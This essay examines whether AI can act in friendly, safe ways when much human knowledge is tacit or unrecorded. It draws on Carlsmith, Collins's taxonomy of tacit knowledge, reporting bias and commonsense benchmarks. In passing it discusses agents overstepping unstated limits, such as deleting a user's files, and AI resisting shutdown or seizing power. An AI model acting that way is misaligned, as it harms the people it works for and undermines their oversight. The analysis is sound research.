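A very intelligent machine may understand what people mean without being motivated to act on it. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human pleasure, and it plans to put everybody on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs. The AI may see that nobody meant this and carry on anyway, because its goal is pleasure, whatever the person meant. So it is no answer to say that an AI too stupid to understand the request would also be too stupid to carry out the plan. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* alludes to this possibility with the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". When the motive is missing, knowledge can even make matters worse, just as a con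 man who understands what his victims leave unsaid is more dangerous than one who doesn't.

Developers who tell an AI to do what people really mean still have to give it a motive to follow that instruction, and they can't use a finished superintelligence's understanding to design the system that will become one. Language models ease this timing problem because they learn a lot about people early in their development. Carlsmith points out that pretraining on human text plausibly gives them concepts such as helpfulness and honesty at a very early stage. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. A model can still understand honesty without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

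Carlsmith also argues that a safe AI need not be human-like. He accepts that an AI pursuing long-term goals of its own with extreme force would be dangerous unless the goals were exactly right, a worry similar to the theorem about goals with omitted attributes. But he doesn't think developers should aim to build one. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses rogue actions such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. Whether an AI behaves this way depends mainly on its motives about its own actions, which could be quite strange as long as they produced safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. He notes that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they sort pictures in somewhat inhuman ways.

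An AI probably needs much less knowledge of people to allow itself to be shut down than to make their lives go well, and it could avoid seizing power while knowing little about any particular person. But an agent that deletes the father's letters does harm by following an instruction, even though it would be easy to switch off. Whether safety requires knowledge of what people leave unsaid therefore depends partly on which harms count as safety failures. A friendly AI, by definition, also avoids harming the people it works for, so it needs either more of that knowledge or a good sense of when to ask.

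Carlsmith doesn't claim that the first of these is easy. Strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful strategy that its prohibitions don't quite cover. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to reject opportunities for power. If people have to do so at all, he wants them to move on quickly.

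*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* welcomes language models' apparent ability to understand human values and act on them with nuance, but it raises a similar doubt about these models. Agreement between Claude and humans about what is good in the present world offers little assurance about what a future Claude would find if it searched hard for improvements. Small differences between its concepts and human ones could matter a great deal among the unfamiliar possibilities such a search would turn up. The post treats this as a reason to keep the model corrigible, so that people can reject the results.

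### Why agents overstep

When an AI agent does something it had no authority to do, its behaviour may not show whether it was ignorant or indifferent. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested obeyed nearly every rule they had read and broke most of the rules that were left out. Indifference to rules can't easily explain that difference, so ignorance of the particular rules must explain most of it.

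It is less clear why the agents so rarely asked whether there were any limits. Perhaps it didn't occur to them, in which case a better understanding of people and their work might help. They may have had grounds to suspect a limit but gone ahead to finish the task. Or they may have had the relevant knowledge without using it, like the models that could say what a character in a story didn't know but mispredicted what the character would do. The compliance rates are consistent with any of these explanations.

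To narrow down why a model took an action its user objected to, researchers could describe the action to the same model in a separate conversation and ask whether the user would object. If the model usually failed to predict the objection, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it usually predicted the objection, they could run the task again with an instruction to consider unstated limits before acting. A model that had merely failed to use its knowledge should then do better, but so might one whose only goal was to follow explicit instructions.

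## Three kinds of tacit knowledge

An AI that lacks some piece of knowledge about a person can ask, but whether asking works depends on why the person never said it. Polanyi's slogan that we can know more than we can tell is ambiguous about the reason. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the slogan could mean that people can't tell everything at any one time, or that they can never tell some of it.

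Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what stops anyone from stating it:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because of secrecy, habit, cost or not noticing.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the trained body and brain, like balance on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it, but the person who has it usually can't.
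- *Collective* tacit knowledge is held by a community, and people learn it by living there. What counts as rude is an example. As far as Collins can foresee, nobody will be able to spell it out.

Collins also calls the three kinds weak, medium and strong, according to how far each resists being made explicit. They usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who in every case has to spend time around people with the knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, he admits that all his earlier writing had failed to distinguish them. The distinction matters because premise 3 is much weaker if most of what an AI is missing is relational.

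### What the laser builders could have said

In the early 1970s, Collins studied how British scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that already worked in some American laboratories. He visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy it and published the results in 1974. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and all those who did succeed had got something crucial from personal contact and discussion.

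The evidence from half a dozen laboratories shows that the written material available at the time wasn't enough, but it can't show that writing could never have been. Collins hadn't set out to test Polanyi's idea, which he first heard of when a referee told him that his paper was about tacit knowledge. Decades later he concluded that a lot of the builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that somebody could have told them.

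He gives five reasons why relational knowledge stays unsaid:

- People *conceal* it. Some laser scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One said he had always told the truth, but "not the whole truth".
- It is *ostensive*, meaning that people have to point at it. Everything is in plain view, but a description would be too complex to say or take in.
- It is *logistically demanding*. An old warehouseman can find any part that someone describes to him but couldn't list where everything is. His employer could number the racks and write a catalogue, but may find it cheaper to keep him.
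- The two sides have *mismatched saliences*. The teacher doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
- It is *unrecognised*. Someone does a thing the right way without knowing that it matters.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) gives a good example of mismatched saliences. The quality factor of a crystal measures how slowly it stops ringing after it is struck. For about 20 years, a group in Moscow had claimed that sapphire could have a quality factor of up to 400 million, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. It was difficult to hang the crystal from a thread without losing its energy to the thread. A group in Glasgow had been using steel piano wire, while the Moscow group used a fine Chinese silk, having found by trial and error that other silks worked less well.

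This can be said in one sentence, but the Glasgow group understood how much the thread and its clamps mattered only after working beside a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov. In June 1999, during another of his visits, they finally measured more than 100 million. One of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The TEA laser is the example of unrecognised knowledge. Some early builders copied a working laser, including its short electrical leads, without knowing that the length of the leads mattered. Another builder, Bob Harrison, knew the leads had to be short, but he made them too long and his laser didn't work. To shorten them enough, he had to mount large, heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Scientists later worked out that the inductance of the leads was crucial, and builders came to accept a limit of 8 inches.

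Collins thinks people could make any single item of relational knowledge explicit, but not all of it at once, because that would require them to give up secrets, know what was in each other's heads, and finish all of science.

A machine could in principle acquire relational knowledge, but asking people works better for some of it than for the rest. A scientist can reveal a secret if he chooses to. A photograph may be enough to convey something people would otherwise have to point at, and cheap software might change the cost calculation that kept the warehouseman in his job. Asking is less reliable when neither side knows which question matters. The translator who wanted space on her laptop never thought to say that her colleagues' files were off limits, and an agent that saw nothing special about the folder would have had no reason to ask.

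A builder who copied the laser's leads couldn't say, when asked, that their length mattered, because he didn't know. Premise 3 therefore covers some knowledge that is easy to state once somebody has noticed it. A machine might still learn it by copying the builder or measuring what he built, so this knowledge gives premise 4 much less support.

Some critics doubt that relational knowledge is tacit. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls it an "interloper", because a person who keeps a secret has explicit knowledge and everyone else is just ignorant. Thornton instead doubts that there was any knowledge in the case of the leads, because nobody seems to have known that their length mattered.

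Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend always specifying for whom and when a piece of knowledge is tacit. This is useful for AI because a rule that a folder is off limits may be explicit for two colleagues who agreed on it, tacit for a new assistant who guesses it, and unknown to a software agent. It may also matter who gains from calling something tacit. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, is interested in how people use the blurred line between tacit and explicit strategically, including in labour conflicts. For example, a worker whose employer wants to automate his job has a reason to say that nobody could explain how to do it.

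### A formula for riding a bicycle

Polanyi's rule for cyclists left out a constant, so it can't give the actual radius of the curve they should steer. In a simple model that ignores the spin of the wheels, gravity supplies the constant:

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\alpha} \approx \frac{v^2}{g\alpha}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\alpha$ is the angle of tilt, $g$ is 9.8 m/s², and the approximation holds for small angles in radians. The formula gives these curves:

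| Speed | Tilt | Radius of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 2° | 73 m |
| 18 km/h | 4° | 36 m |
| 9 km/h | 2° | 18 m |

To use it, a rider would have to judge the tilt to within a degree or so, work out the radius, and turn the handlebars the right amount, repeatedly, before the bicycle fell. No human can do that. In a magazine article that Thornton quotes, Collins suggested that a robot with much faster reactions might be able to, which would make this aspect of cycling "not quite so tacit after all".

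The robot would need more than Polanyi's formula. A bicycle following exactly the curve the formula gives stays at the same tilt, and it has to turn more sharply to come upright. But engineers have worked out the rest. The *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers* for a volume on Collins's scheme mentions that robots can already ride bicycles, and Héder (2026), in *Knowing your robot*, says that robots that can do such things are a common experience today.

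Somatic knowledge is therefore hard to state because of the limits of human bodies. People can't observe their own nerves and muscles well enough to describe what they are doing, and they react too slowly to use a description that someone else has worked out. A machine needn't have either limitation, so Collins classes somatic knowledge, like relational knowledge, as explicable in principle.

Collins defines "explicable" broadly, to cover anything that someone can describe at greater length, convert from a description into a form that works, build a machine to do, or explain scientifically. Thornton objects that if engineers built a cycling robot, every cyclist's knowledge would become less tacit, even though no cyclist had learned anything. He thinks Collins has confused knowledge of a task with the task itself. A skilled typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, while a beginner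 has to look for them. An automatic typing machine does the same task but doesn't know anything.

Thornton seems right about this, and his distinction is useful for the argument about friendly AI. Premise 3 is about what people can tell others, and a robot's abilities don't change that. Premise 4 is about whether a machine could get the knowledge or an adequate substitute some other way, and the cycling robot has such a substitute.

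In chess, too, computers beat grandmasters without programmers having to extract whatever the grandmasters knew. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus believed grandmasters saw the board as a whole, in a way that nobody could fully explain, and wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat one. Computers won by calculating only a little further ahead than before and combining this with estimates of each position's strength.

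It is easy to tell who has won a game of chess or whether a bicycle has fallen over, so engineers can test a substitute for a chess player or cyclist without consulting the expert it replaces. When success means doing what people would find kind or fair, engineers need those people's judgement to test the substitute.

### Why a rule is not enough

Cyclists can't use Polanyi's formula to balance because they can't apply it quickly enough while riding. Ryle and Wittgenstein gave reasons to think that a rule can also be insufficient when there is plenty of time to apply it.

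Ryle's chess player, who memorised every maxim and still played badly, illustrates a more general argument that acting intelligently does not always require first considering a proposition about how to act. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, since they may recall the wrong maxim, or recall the right one too late. If every intelligent act required considering a proposition first, they would have to consider another proposition in order to consider this one intelligently, and another before that, and would never act.

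Stanley and Williamson replied in 2001 that the regress never starts, because people can use knowledge without first considering it. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone who opens a door uses her knowledge that she can open it by turning the knob and pushing, but she doesn't have to put this to herself in words or thoughts.

They also had to say which fact a person with a skill knows. On their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. This condition seems too weak, because a man who can't ride might watch her and correctly think, "That is a way for me to ride." They therefore added that she must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", which is, roughly, how people think of an action when they know how to do it.

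Their reply depends heavily on that addition, and it isn't obvious what a practical mode of presentation is. Whatever it is, the man can't acquire it just by reading a true sentence about cycling, so the reply doesn't make skills any easier to pass on in words.

The regress isn't much of an obstacle to machines either. A computer chip's circuits carry out an instruction without looking up a rule for how to do it. Ryle's argument implies that something other than a rule must apply the rules, but not that it must be a human mind.

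Wittgenstein's argument concerns what makes one way of applying a rule correct. Collins, as Thornton recounts, illustrates it with the series "2, 4, 6, 8". Asked to go on in the same way, nearly everyone says "10, 12, 14, 16", but in a crowd of cheering children the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Even the more precise instruction "add 2 each time" allows different answers, since someone who wrote "82, 822, 8222" would also be adding a 2 in a sense.

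Everyday rules have the same problem. Collins's example is the rule not to walk too close to other people in the street. To follow it, a person has to know what "too close" means and how it varies with the circumstances, then how to recognise which circumstances they are in, and so on. The rule "keep the leads short" wasn't enough for Harrison, whose leads were short by his own standards but not by those of people who built TEA lasers.

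Collins concludes that people must fill the gap with tacit knowledge they share as members of a community. Thornton thinks this misreads Wittgenstein, who denied that a teacher leaves the pupil to guess some essential part of an explanation. The teacher has no fuller explanation, even for himself. Wittgenstein also observed that a doubt can be possible without anybody having it. Most people who hear "add 2" just carry on correctly.

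If Thornton is right, there may be no hidden knowledge behind the rule that a machine could extract. An AI would have to respond to explanations as people do. Testers can check this only on particular cases, and an AI that gave the expected answer in all of them might still get the next one wrong. Zhu had a similar worry about AI that generalises differently from people. In theory a human pupil could do the same, but long experience suggests that people who have learned to add 2 rarely write "82".

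### Salutes and greetings

Rules are especially inadequate for actions that depend on social context. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch called these actions *polimorphic*, and those that anyone can reproduce by repeating the movement *mimeomorphic*. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) uses a salute as an example of a mimeomorphic action and a greeting as an example of a polimorphic one. The right movements for a greeting change with the social situation, so someone who repeated the same greeting everywhere would sometimes seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

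A machine can perform a mimeomorphic action by playing back a recording. Collins mentions a machine that learns to spray-paint chairs from a recording of someone doing it. But a recorded greeting that suits an office on Monday morning might be dreadful at a funeral. To greet people properly, a machine has to tell what sort of occasion it is and what would count as a greeting there, and it would be hopeless to write a rule for every occasion. People also break rules in ways that others accept. For example, a guest who has just heard bad news may leave a party without saying goodbye and not be thought rude.

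The two types of action are harder to separate in practice. A soldier may salute with the same arm movement each time, but he needs to know whom to salute, and his comrades need to know when a salute is sarcastic.

Many skills combine several kinds of tacit knowledge. A cyclist uses somatic knowledge to balance but needs collective knowledge to ride in traffic, where she has to judge what drivers expect and will put up with. Collins says that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how imperfect a finished loaf may be and still be acceptable. He adds that a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent's head with a baseball bat, but this would not be a right move. In both examples, collective knowledge determines what counts as doing the job well. An engineer building a substitute would therefore need some of that knowledge, or help from people who have it, even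 to tell whether the substitute worked.

Collins leaves open the possibility that collective knowledge will one day be made explicit. He allows that "some genius" may explain social life scientifically tomorrow, but he doesn't think small steps from present knowledge will produce such an explanation. In his book, he uses "cannot" in this limited sense when he says that we cannot make a rechargeable car battery with the energy density of petrol unless someone invents a principle that nobody can yet foresee. He acknowledges that some people will see only a lack of technical competence where he sees a technological impossibility.

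Taber is more optimistic. He argues that if people can detect the cues that show what is appropriate, then someone could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. This shows that codifying the cues is conceivable, but not that anyone could finish doing it. The argument about rules suggests that the program would keep needing further cues to interpret the ones it had.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, questions whether collective knowledge exists. He thinks a fully social account of how people understand and interpret things can explain what Collins uses collective knowledge to explain. If he is right, a machine has no separate store of collective knowledge to acquire. But it would still have to learn what individuals pick up from one another, which may be just as hard.

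In 2010, Collins thought that machines would not be able to mimic polimorphic actions until what he called the "socialization problem" was solved. The AI he had criticised for decades relied on rules that programmers took from their own understanding or from interviews with experts. By 2024, he thought neural networks had come much closer to human socialisation, because they can learn from a changing society without a person adding each new rule. He still did not equate learning from the internet with being socialised. Neural networks date from the 1950s and 1960s, and he attributes their revival partly to cheaper computing power. That makes it harder to be confident that further progress depends on an unforeseeable new principle.

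His broad definition of "explicable" also leads to an odd result. If a language model learned to greet people as well as they greet each other, the knowledge would count as explicit, because someone would have built a machine that does the task. Yet nobody could read that knowledge in the model's billions of numbers. To check whether the model had learned it correctly, someone would have to try it on many occasions and ask people whether they felt properly greeted.

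## What the written record leaves out

Premise 2 says that an important part of what people know and want is unrecorded. Training data obviously leaves a lot out, since nobody has written down where most people keep their scissors. The premise matters only if the missing knowledge is important and likely to stay missing, which depends on why nobody recorded it. There are at least six reasons:

| Why there is no record | Example | Would collecting more data help? |
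|---|---|---|
| It is too obvious to mention | The car has to be at the car wash | More text of the same kind helps little. Video helps, and so does asking people for it |
| People only say it aloud | Why a team of programmers rejected the simpler design | Yes, if someone records the conversation |
| It is private to a firm or household | Which neighbour has the spare key | Yes, but only with permission |
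| It is local to a time and place | The back gate is stuck this week | Only if the data arrives before someone fixes the gate |
| It belongs to an oral culture or a thinly written language | How a fishing village decides who gets the best landing place | Partly, if the village wants to take part |
| Nobody has noticed it | The laser builders' short leads, before anyone knew that length mattered | Only if a recording happens to capture it |

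The reasons knowledge goes unrecorded often overlap. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw recalls visiting a chemical company that had just installed a central control room for its plant and found that it gave them less control than expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate trouble from a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around, which they couldn't do from the control room. This knowledge was local and private to the firm, and whoever planned the control room apparently hadn't noticed how much the plant relied on it. Microphones could have recorded the sounds, but nobody had a reason to install any until the operators stopped walking around.

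### Why text misleads about ordinary life

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so anyone who learned about people only by counting words would conclude that they murder each other more often than they breathe. Similarly, "was late" appeared about 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000.

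Crashes show the size of the distortion, because there are official statistics to compare with the text:

| | US crashes in 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in the web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 |

This is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 0.4 per car crash. These ratios are rough because the mentions also include crashes in other years and countries.

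Gordon and Van Durme also looked at Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims. From a large collection of texts, it extracted about 935,000 instances of the claim that people may have eyes, but only 1,568 of the claim that they may have spleens. Cyc, a knowledge base that people built largely by hand, had a similar problem. According to its founder, Douglas Lenat, it once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its records were famous.

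Writing leaves things out partly because, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed, people who are trying to be helpful say as much as the listener needs and no more. Readers assume a man has two legs, so writers rarely say how many he has unless he is missing one. People also prefer to write about what interests them, even when it isn't surprising. A report on a forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed.

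Some of this bias is useful for an AI that is supposed to help people. Reports of forest fires are quite a good guide to what people care about, even though they may not show how many chipmunks died. Gordon and Van Durme similarly argue that when a program learns that John is a person, concluding that he probably has a job is more useful than concluding that he has skin cells.

People seldom write about things they value but have never had to worry about losing. For example, hardly anyone thanks a dentist for not going through their coat pockets. If a rule is so basic that nobody breaks it, people may write little about it, and an AI agent could be the first to break it.

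### How much current models still miss

A language model does more than count words, so the 2013 figures don't show what a modern model has learned. But reporting bias did affect some earlier models. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how likely a sheep is to be black, presumably because "black sheep" is an idiom and people rarely mention the colour of an ordinary sheep.

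Researchers can see what a caption leaves out by comparing it with the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone is more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for phrases such as "left of", and checked samples by hand. By their estimate, only 0.1% of captions describe where one thing is relative to another and another 0.1% say what is absent, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

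They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, trained on between 80 million and two billion images. Larger models and more data did not improve performance on spatial relations or on telling "before" from "after". They helped very slightly with negation and more with counting, but at that rate, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

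People supplied much more of the missing information when they were asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs. Under the instructions for COCO, an older dataset, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these details, the counts rose to 52 and 44. But asking for one kind of information did not produce the others, and making people write longer captions mostly produced more of what they already tended to include. Whoever collects the data therefore has to know what is missing. Having a language model write the captions doesn't avoid the problem, because it was trained on text by people who leave the same things out.

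The best of the commercial models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did much better than OpenCLIP. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 97% on before and after, but 64.7% on negation, where people scored 100%. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 inferred what captions leave out or OpenAI paid people to write it down.

More recent tests use text questions like the one about the car wash. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a dock to have a boat repaired. The models averaged 40% on questions of this type. Over all 100 questions, the best model scored 80.3%, and OpenAI's models improved from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 70.7% for GPT-5.4. The test had only five questions of each type and no formal human baseline. Tang also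 reports that each model answered every question ten times, but the stated total of 300 answers per model implies three times.

Tang thinks the models contain the information that the car has to be at the car wash but don't use it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* gives some support for this. Each of its 1,145 questions hides an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the misleading framing, the models could often produce the fact they had failed to use.

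The researchers had selected questions that a strong model got wrong, so the 54.8% figure is weak evidence about everyday use. Their follow-up also concerned cases in which a model had noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so it is not surprising that the model had the knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 raised no objection in 31.1% of its answers, and it is less clear what the model knew in those cases.

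Even so, models seem to have learned many facts that people rarely bother to state. This counts against premise 2 for knowledge that nearly everyone shares. It is less reassuring about whether a model will act safely, because an agent that has learned a fact but doesn't use it may do as much damage as one that never learned it.

### Knowledge that only one person has

Millions of people know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, so millions of texts may contain hints of it. Texts are much less likely to contain hints of a fact that only one person knows. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that an economy depends heavily on facts of this second kind. He was criticising central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy.

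Hayek said that finding the best plan would be a problem of pure logic if a planner knew every available resource and everyone's preferences. But nobody has all this information. It exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-full, and an estate agent whose knowledge is almost entirely of temporary opportunities.

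Hayek thought this knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be decisive. He concluded that planners should leave decisions that depend on this knowledge to the "man on the spot". That person could learn from prices most of what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, for example, its users need to know only that it costs more, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

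The point about statistics applies less to AI, because a computer can process individual records without first reducing them to totals. A system with access to every shipping company's bookings might find the half-empty steamer. It would need constant access, though, because the steamer would have sailed long before the next model finished training.

Hayek was also arguing against a single planner, whereas many copies of an AI can each work for one person and see some of what that person sees. The agent on the translator's laptop has direct access to her files, at least, and can check whether last night's backup ran. The need for this kind of knowledge is a good reason for an agent to look around before it acts, but a weak reason to think that an AI can't be friendly.

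What people want is harder to look up. Hayek wrote that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends. Prices reveal some of this, since a manufacturer who badly needs tin will pay more for it. But the translator's scans of her father's letters have no market price, and she has probably never had to decide how much disk space they are worth.

Firms often keep the reasons for their decisions only in people's heads. Shaw cites a warning that software development is an oral tradition, in which teams write little down and most of what they write is out of date. Societies can pass down a culture by word of mouth over generations, but programmers change jobs too quickly for this to work well. She also reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

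### Languages and communities with little writing

Thousands of languages have very little written literature. If a community passes on its customs by word of mouth, most of what a model can read about those customs may come from outsiders.

Kamath and colleagues tested a version of OpenCLIP trained on English captions plus captions translated into English from other languages. It did better on negation than the same model trained only on English captions, but worse on the other three skills. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. That goes too far, because the captions came only from languages that people write on the web, and translation may have removed some of the differences. They also cite earlier work showing that people from different cultures describe different features of the same picture, so other languages probably add knowledge, though not these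 particular skills.

Tang translated all 100 BrainBench questions from English into Chinese, adapting them where necessary, and the models' average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%. But Chinese is one of the best-recorded languages in the world. The translated questions also tested whether models can use the same common sense in Chinese, not whether they lack something that Chinese speakers know and English speakers don't.

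Even in well-documented countries, everyday local knowledge can be hard for an outsider to find. On a cycling trip in Finland, Shaw needed alcohol for her camping stove. She knew its Finnish name and two brand names, but it took her a day and a half to find out that it was sold only at petrol stations with staff. Many Finns could presumably have told her. She also warns that people may be unable to explain some of their culture's norms in terms that a software developer understands.

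Recording more speech would help cover communities that write little. But speakers leave out what their listeners already know, so the recordings would also have a reporting bias. A fishing village that has always shared its landing places the same way may discuss the arrangement only when somebody breaks it. Some communities may also have good reasons not to let a company record them.

### How physicists ignored a paper

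Collins and Thorne give a detailed example, from gravitational-wave research, of knowledge that people pass on mainly by talking. Physicists detect gravitational waves with extremely sensitive instruments called interferometers, which compare beams of light that travel through long tubes. The standard designs pump the air out of the tubes. A physics professor had written a radical critique of this approach, and Collins sent the paper to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists and asked whether they would follow it up.

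Nothing about the paper looked amateurish. One physicist called it professionally done, with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained. But they all recognised it as fringe science and left it alone. Collins combined their answers with his own knowledge of the field to produce eight reasons:

1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways that were partly tacit.
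3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific achievement.
7. The same small circle of authors kept appearing in the journal and citing one another.
8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, of a sort that physicists had long since stopped taking seriously.

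The physicists gave all of these reasons except the one about training, which is Collins's own. He and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make such judgements almost entirely in small groups of experts, where most of the discussion is spoken. Language models can't take part in those discussions and are mostly limited to what the experts later publish.

Many of the reasons do leave written traces, however. A model could look up how often physicists cite the journal, what else the author has published, and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from text alone. They reply that physicists would be uncomfortable relying on such statistics, which would rule out every radical new idea. The physicists knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. They had listened to Joe Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than others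 believed. Collins and Thorne add that physicists are especially likely to listen to a wild idea if its author has earned respect.

That reply shows that citation counts are not enough, but it doesn't show that a model would judge the paper badly. Collins and Thorne don't report asking a model to assess it. Training on the history of physics would also teach a model that unpopular ideas are sometimes right.

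Recording the physicists' conversations would provide some of what is missing. Physicists control who takes part in their discussions, but Collins and Thorne worry that a model trained on everyone's recorded speech would absorb the views of cranks along with those of experts, and that its developers could not correct so much material afterwards.

### The game show after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also tested models on a problem that nobody had discussed in print, which they adapted from the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. After the contestant chooses box A, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. Box A has the car one time in three, so switching wins it two times in three.

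In 2023, Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could see what was behind each door. About a year later, models were answering correctly. Collins and Thorne suppose that later models had learned from online discussion of the question, or that developers had added a correction by hand.

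In one version of the Monty Hall problem, tried on 20 models in late April 2025, the players are a few survivors of the apocalypse. The contestant has chosen box A, and the host has revealed a goat in box C. Should the contestant switch? All 20 models said yes. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered whether it might change what the contestant wanted.

Fourteen people also replied after the original puzzle and its solution were explained to them. Collins and Thorne rejected two replies that gave no reason and two that disputed the standard solution. The other ten people all suggested that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a goat two times in three. One person suggested taking box C, where the goat was already visible, which guarantees a goat if the host allows it.

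The difference is large, and would be even if all four rejected replies counted against the humans. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because the people had just read about the original puzzle, which may have made them look for what had changed. The 20 models included six versions of ChatGPT, so they were not 20 independent tests, and all are now well over a year old.

More importantly for premise 2, the knowledge needed to answer the question was already on record. Novels and films about the end of civilisation often feature people who run out of petrol and need food. The models probably had the relevant facts and failed to use them, as with the car wash. Collins and Thorne allow for something like this in discussing "overshadowing", in which a familiar problem dominates a model's answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4o was given a problem in which someone puts a dead cat in a box with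 a radioactive isotope. It gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive a day later, as in the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment.

Collins and Thorne claim that models seem to get cleverer because people are writing more down. They accept that better designs and training also help, but think that sudden improvement on a particular kind of question often comes from new text or human correction. They expect models to solve the paper's own puzzle within a year or two of publication.

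If they are right, premise 2 becomes weaker over time for any particular piece of knowledge, because somebody notices that models lack it and writes about it, and later models learn it. Collins and Thorne don't think the gap will ever close completely, because new knowledge keeps starting out in conversation. But friendliness may depend mostly on older knowledge. What people consider cruel usually changes slowly enough for people to write about the change, while what the translator wants done with a folder she made this morning is too new to be in the written record.

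### Inference or later recording

The opposing view is that models don't have to wait for someone to write a fact down, because text contains many clues to what it leaves unstated. Gordon and Van Durme give examples:

- "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs.
- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.
- "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.
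- "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them.

People leave out the obvious until something unexpected happens, and then they often reveal what they had expected. Pretraining rewards a model for learning these expectations. A model can better predict the "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" if it has learned in some form that glasses usually break when dropped.

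Such clues may still fit more than one explanation. Shaw compares a model's training data to shadows on a wall. An object that casts a square shadow from the front, a triangular one from the side and a round one from above could be a solid block or a folding paper cup, and the shadows don't show which. Something similar happens with software. She reports that several papers at a 2026 conference used AI to reconstruct the design of programs from their code. They largely succeeded in finding the parts and how these depended on one another, but mostly failed to recover the programmers' ideas behind that arrangement.

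It is hard to tell whether a model inferred a fact or read it. The car wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* reports that the discussion on Hacker News reached 943 comments, and that someone later published a set of tests based on the question. Any model trained since then may have read the answer, so success on that exact question would be very weak evidence that the model inferred it.

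Researchers could get better evidence by writing many variants of such a question and publishing only half of them. If later models improved only on the published half, they would probably have learned from the new text. If they improved equally on both halves, publishing those particular answers could not explain the improvement. The models might still have become better at using what they had already learned, rather than inferring anything new.

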